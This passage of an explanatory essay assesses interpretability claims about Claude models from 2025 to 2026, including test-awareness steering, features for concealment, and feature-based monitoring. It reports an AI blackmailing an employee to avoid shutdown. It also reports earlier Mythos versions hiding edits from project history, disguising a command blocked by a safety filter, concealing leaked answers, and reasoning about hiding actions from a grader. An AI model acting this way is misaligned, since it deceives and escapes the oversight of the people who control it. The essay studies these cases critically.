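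Nanda therefore wants developers to combine methods. Besides interpretability, they could set traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions, or train it to be more forthcoming. Suppose one method misses 20% of lies and another misses 30%. If their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 6%. But if the second method also misses every lie the first one misses, together they still miss 20%.

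Nanda's argument depends on interpretability failing in different cases from the other methods. There is some reason to expect this, because a model that gives a perfect performance in a test still has to compute it. But a probe built only from examples of lying in behavioural tests could easily miss the lies that those tests miss. The argument gives developers a reason to keep an imperfect detector, provided they measure what it catches that the other methods don't.

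## Claims in 2025 and 2026 to see what Claude is thinking

With the tools of 2024, researchers could find a feature and turn it up or down, but they could not follow the steps a model took from question to answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method that traces some of these steps for short prompts. Public claims became bolder as the tools improved. Anthropic and the journalists covering it began to describe what Claude planned, noticed and made up, and CBS reported that researchers had seen signs of panic.

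### Tracing an answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes the two papers for general readers. The researchers trained a second model, built from interpretable features, to approximate Claude 3.5 Haiku, and traced which features activated which others. They call this method an "AI microscope".

When researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active first, followed by features for Austin being its capital. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Simply disrupting the model could have produced any wrong answer, so getting the capital of the substituted state suggests that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

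Anthropic wrote in the summary that it could catch Claude "in the act" of making up an argument to agree with a user. The researchers gave Haiku a hard maths problem with a wrong hint about the answer, and saw it work backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found "no evidence at all" that it had.

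The evidence that Claude worked backwards is stronger than the evidence that it did no calculation, because the researchers observed the steps of working backwards. Anthropic acknowledges that even on short prompts its method captures only a fraction of what Claude computes, so the calculation could have happened in the part the researchers couldn't see.

Fortune covered the research on the day it came out. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, wrote that Claude was capable of lying about its reasoning to please a user. Anthropic had instead used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshitting", which means giving an answer without caring whether it is true. Haiku could lie about its reasoning only if it knew how it had reached its answer. Anthropic's research on addition suggests that it often doesn't know, since it added numbers by one method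 and then described a different one, the method taught in schools.

In Fortune, Kahn also reversed one finding. He reported that the model invents its reasoning for easy questions that it can answer at once. In Anthropic's example, the model's stated reasoning matched its features for an easy problem (the square root of 0.64), but it invented a calculation for a hard one.

Near the end, he improves on Anthropic's summary of the limits by explaining that the method doesn't capture attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more weight to some parts of a prompt than to others. Anthropic left this out, though it did mention that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

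Josh Batson told Kahn that "in another year or two" researchers would know more about how these models think than about how people think. His colleague Jack Lindsey sounded less confident when he told Scientific American that it was hard to draw a causal flowchart even for how a model knew that 2 + 3 = 5. Both statements could be true, because nobody has such a flowchart for people either.

### Does Claude behave because it suspects a test?

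In September 2025 Anthropic used interpretability for the first time in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and risks. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model often wrote that it suspected a test, and that it rarely misbehaved when it did. The card addresses the concern that the model might also recognise tests without mentioning them, which would make good test results a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

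The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. On scenarios designed to tempt the model, the features whose activity rose most included "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

No feature was labelled "this is a test", so the team inferred recognition of a test from these four related topics. A person had also replaced the automatic labels of all four features. The same lists contained features for sexual role-play, JavaScript and the colons in structured data, which the researchers sensibly chose to leave out of their later experiments.

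They then steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten of these were features: the four already described and six others with labels about fiction, dreams or illusions. They made the other four directions by subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on another. For example, they subtracted its activity on "The following is a real scenario" from its activity on "The following is a fictional scenario".

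| Test | Unsteered answers that mention a test | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations, such as a chance to delete evidence | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the first test, the team also pushed the model equally hard along ten random features, and it took no harmful actions. This rules out the explanation that any strong push makes a model misbehave. Even when pushed in the most effective direction, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts.

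Another explanation is that steering made the model less alert to wrongdoing. The feature for fake or suspicious content promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious", which would suit a scenario about fraud whether or not it was a test. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that its directions mix recognition of a test with ethics, and one transcript supports this view. With that feature turned down, the model used data marked "do not use", but it had evidently noticed the rule, because it wrote at the time that it was violating the policy.

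These experiments show that the features can affect behaviour. To find out whether they ordinarily do, the researchers took 1,000 answers from an earlier, unsteered version and tried to tell harmful from harmless ones by the features' activity. Among answers that didn't mention a test, this worked only slightly better than chance, which is too weak to flag harmful answers reliably. Nobody had published a test of whether the deception features of 2024 could detect such conduct in the model itself.

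Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, and that its comparison of the two versions had turned up no features related to deception or secrecy. It added that the experiments were "far from airtight". It guessed that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

### "Panic" on 60 Minutes

Two months later, Batson appeared on the CBS programme 60 Minutes. CBS News' written version, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, describes a test in which Claude ran the email account of a fictional company. Claude learned from the emails that someone was about to shut it down and that Kyle, the only employee who could prevent this, was having an affair. It threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown within five minutes.

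CBS News reported that when Claude recognised the threat to itself, Batson's team noticed "patterns of activity they identified as panic". Batson said that when Claude read about the affair, it saw an opportunity for blackmail. The same passage describes Claude as having "no thoughts or feelings" and doesn't explain how it could then panic.

This most likely means that the team had matched some pattern of activity with the concept of panic. CBS did not name the method, describe the evidence for the label or report whether suppressing the pattern would have prevented the threat. Its report therefore supports only the claim that Claude represented the concept of panic. A feature for panic might well be active on any tense story about an imminent shutdown, including one in which Kyle is the one panicking.

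The Sonnet 4.5 card, which Anthropic had already published, shows the opening of a similar blackmail scenario on which features connected with fake content, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety were all active. CBS did not name the version of Claude in its report, so the same may not be true of that model. If it is, CBS could have told viewers with as much justification that Claude recognised the story as made up.

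In a June article for Tech Policy Press, Eryk Salvaggio discussed a similar test of Claude Opus 4, in which 84% of the answers described blackmail. He traced such behaviour to the wording of the test, pointing out that the prompt supplied the threat and the compromising secret, and left only blackmail or acceptance of the shutdown. He objected to news reports that made the black box sound like a mystery about Claude's moral reasoning.

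He compared the blackmail with another Anthropic scenario, in which researchers told Claude to "act boldly in service of your values" and showed it signs of fraud in a trial of an imaginary drug. Claude wrote emails reporting the fraud, and he thought this was just what the prompt called for.

He is right that the prompt explains much of the drama, and CBS did tell its audience that the researchers had designed the test to leave Claude few options. But in the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, researchers changed the model's internal activity without changing the prompts, and it went from refusing to delete incriminating files to deleting them. Predicting the model's behaviour therefore also requires knowing something about how it processes the prompt.

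More practically, Salvaggio demanded that companies disclose their training data, their hidden instructions to models and how they filter answers. He called this transparency, as distinct from interpretability, and described the secrecy as "just a policy decision". Such disclosure requires no interpretability research, and a viewer who had read the whole prompt would probably have been less surprised by the blackmail.

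### The New Yorker's black box

Gideon Lewis-Kraus spent months inside Anthropic for The New Yorker, according to Texas Public Radio (2026), which broadcast an interview with him in February. His article, *What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either*, makes a much weaker claim about what researchers can see. He calls a language model a "monumental pile of small numbers" and writes that we don't really understand how such models work. He takes the advice of Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, that it is all right not to know whether they are intelligent.

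The magazine's less restrained subheading describes researchers examining the "neurons" of Claude's "mind" and putting it on "the therapy couch". One reader objected in the comments that the systems "are computers not people". The newsletter Today in Tabs mocked the profile's search for "the ghost in the machine".

The mockery seems harsh for the article's opening, which gives evidence about behaviour. Anthropic had put a version of Claude in charge of a small office shop, and it claimed to have visited its business partner in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. Lewis-Kraus could report this strange falsehood without suggesting that anyone had found its cause among the features.

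### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is where Anthropic came closest to claiming that it could read a model's intentions. Earlier versions of the model had covered up some of their own actions. In one episode, retold by the newsletter writer akulakov, the model got the answer to a restricted question from an overly broad database query, then submitted it with a deliberately widened margin of error. In another, it found a way to edit files without permission and made sure its changes would not appear in the project's history. In a third, a safety filter blocked a command with special permissions. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then tried to disguise the command.

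Anthropic examined the model's activity during these episodes and found features for "concealment, strategic manipulation, and avoiding suspicion". It concluded that the earlier versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where their answers and written reasoning left this unclear.

This is much better evidence than the passages that activated the 2024 secrecy feature, which were about people such as black-ops teams and anonymous donors. Here the features were active while the model itself was hiding something. But Anthropic's detailed analysis of what appears to be the third episode doesn't support a word as strong as "aware".

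In that analysis, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active while the model wrote its workaround, although the text mentioned none of them. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in plain English. It described the workaround as legitimate, and one description read "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern". Anthropic concluded that the features showed the model was getting round a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong".

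Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, so its descriptions don't settle the question either. But a reader of the summary would think the tools had shown that the model knew it was doing wrong in all three episodes. In at least one, the researchers who looked closely found something more like a belief that the requirements were too strict.

In another episode, the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task and searched the memory of a running program for them. Features for security risks and data leaks grew more active as the search went on. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model represented the search as risky, but wrote that neither tool gave clear evidence that the model knew the search was wrong.

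Steering made the interpretation harder still. When researchers strongly turned up a feature for unsafe and risky code in this episode, the model usually stopped searching and refused to continue, calling the task unsafe. When they turned the feature down, the model also searched less, because it approached the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, misbehaviour became more common after a moderate increase and less common after a larger one. The feature can therefore be active both when a model is about to break a rule and when it is about to refuse. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues had found that a general harm feature contributed to a refusal.

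The effects of emotion were even less intuitive. The researchers made directions for emotions by comparing the model's activity on stories about characters who felt them. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made Mythos more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked, while steering towards frustration and paranoia made it deliberate more and take fewer such actions. The model on CBS was said to show "panic" before a blackmail attempt. Mythos is probably a different model, and the behaviour was different, but its results show that the panic's role in the attempt needs to be tested rather than assumed.

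After a long investigation, Anthropic was fairly confident that the earlier versions were trying to complete users' tasks by unacceptable means and had no unrelated hidden goal. Its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool, and none in the final version of the model. It warned that the rate might be higher in other uses.

Some retellings kept these qualifications better than others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes clear that the misbehaviour came from earlier versions, which were pursuing objectives users had given them. The blogger at monkfrom.earth wrote, "The model wasn't confused. It knew what it was doing." This claim is stronger than the detailed analysis, but only slightly stronger than Anthropic's own summary.

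akulakov wrote that the features were active "while the chain-of-thought was clean", meaning that the model's written reasoning gave nothing away. Anthropic had called it ambiguous. The newsletter's own account of the database episode quotes the model's reasoning about its margin of error, "tight but not implausibly tight", which is not what one would expect from a clean chain of thought.

### What behaviour alone did not show

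Other results in the Mythos card fit akulakov's description better. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic found evidence that the model was reasoning internally about how a grader would score its work, without writing any of this in its scratchpad. In one of them, it was considering how to hide certain actions from the grader. Someone who read only the scratchpad would have missed this reasoning, which makes these episodes the card's best argument for looking inside a model.

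Anthropic also estimated that in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview "privately considers" the possibility that it is being tested. Anthropic had not applied this new method to earlier models, and nobody has an independent record of these private considerations to check the figure against.

In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach describes another Anthropic method, natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activity into English and back. On 26% of the problems in a standard programming test, the translations indicated that Claude registered it was being evaluated, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Few real conversations are tests, so roughly correct translations should produce a gap like this, which makes this kind of claim more credible. Dubach complains, however, that Anthropic's announcement left out three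 structural problems that its researchers had acknowledged in the paper.

Anthropic also trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the models that score answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but Anthropic reported in 2025 that interpretability methods had found features for it. The result is encouraging, although the researchers had planted the goal.

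While training Mythos, Anthropic routinely used features to flag transcripts, for the first time at this scale. Researchers chose concepts such as deception and cheating on tasks, found features for them, and recorded each feature's highest activation in a transcript. The system flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the top 1% of a calibration set. In one flagged transcript, the model searched a file system for grading criteria while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active.

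Using the maximum has a side effect, because a longer transcript has more chances to cross the threshold. Suppose that the calibration transcripts are 1,000 tokens long, so that each has a 1% chance of crossing it, and that stretches of text are independent. The chance for a transcript of *n* tokens is then

$$1-0.99^{\,n/1000}$$

which is about 40% for 50,000 tokens, even if the model does nothing wrong. A fair threshold would therefore need calibration transcripts of similar length.

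To filter out false alarms, Anthropic had Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups. The system discarded groups in which the model was, for example, only reading about deception or writing fiction about it, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest. The discarded groups show that even a carefully chosen feature in a recent model can be active because of the topic alone. The card gives examples of what the alarm caught, but these can't show how much it missed.

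The alarm is still a clear improvement on 2024. Researchers now read features while a model does its own work, and they have tested how turning some of those features up and down affects the same behaviour. People still choose which concepts to look for, decide which labels to rewrite and judge whether an active feature reflects what the model is doing or what it is reading. They also make the inference from "a concealment feature was active" to "the model was aware of deceiving".

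These methods also did not give the first warning about Mythos's worst behaviour. Anthropic tested the model for 24 hours, with interpretability researchers on the team, before allowing staff to use it as an agent. The tests missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic attributes this to the short testing period and the lack of very long tasks, so the episode is better evidence of gaps in what the team tested than of flaws in the tools.

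### Words that Claude is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They introduced a tool, the Jacobian lens, that names a model's internal activity by its effect on what the model will write. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that it measures the average causal effect of each activation on later output over many contexts. In simplified form, the model's readiness to say a word *w* is

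$$r_w=\overline{\left(\frac{\partial y_w}{\partial\mathbf{x}}\right)}\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

where **x** is the model's current activity and *y_w* is the score it will later give to the word. The fraction stands for a list of how much that score changes when each number in **x** rises slightly, and the bar means the average over contexts. If the list for "France" is (2, −1) and the activity is (3, 1), the readiness is 6 − 1 = 5.

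This solves part of the labelling problem. The 2024 labels were based on passages that activated a feature, and some of the labels predicted the feature's effects badly. With the lens, the label is a word that the activity tends to make the model say. The label still doesn't show why the model is ready to say that word. The model might be ready to say "blackmail" because it is about to threaten someone, to refuse, or to summarise an email.

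The researchers use the name "J-space" for the activity that the lens picks out. According to Anthropic's public summary, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still talked normally but "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". They compare this with global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its processing widely available and that we are conscious of this part.

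The comparison also attracted attention. The law firm Paul, Weiss titled a podcast *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*, presenting the most exciting interpretation as a question. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, gives the more useful answer that the research does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

Anthropic invited outside commentary and published it as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the commentators, Dehaene and Naccache, had helped develop global workspace theory. Their *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) describes several rounds of discussion with Lindsey in May and June, while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Anthropic chose the commentators, so this wasn't independent review, but it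 gave experts a chance to influence the claims before the public saw them.

Anthropic found that Claude can speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar without the J-space. This may be the most important result for detecting deceptive models. If a model learned a misleading habit so well that it needed no deliberate reasoning, monitoring only the J-space might not reveal it.
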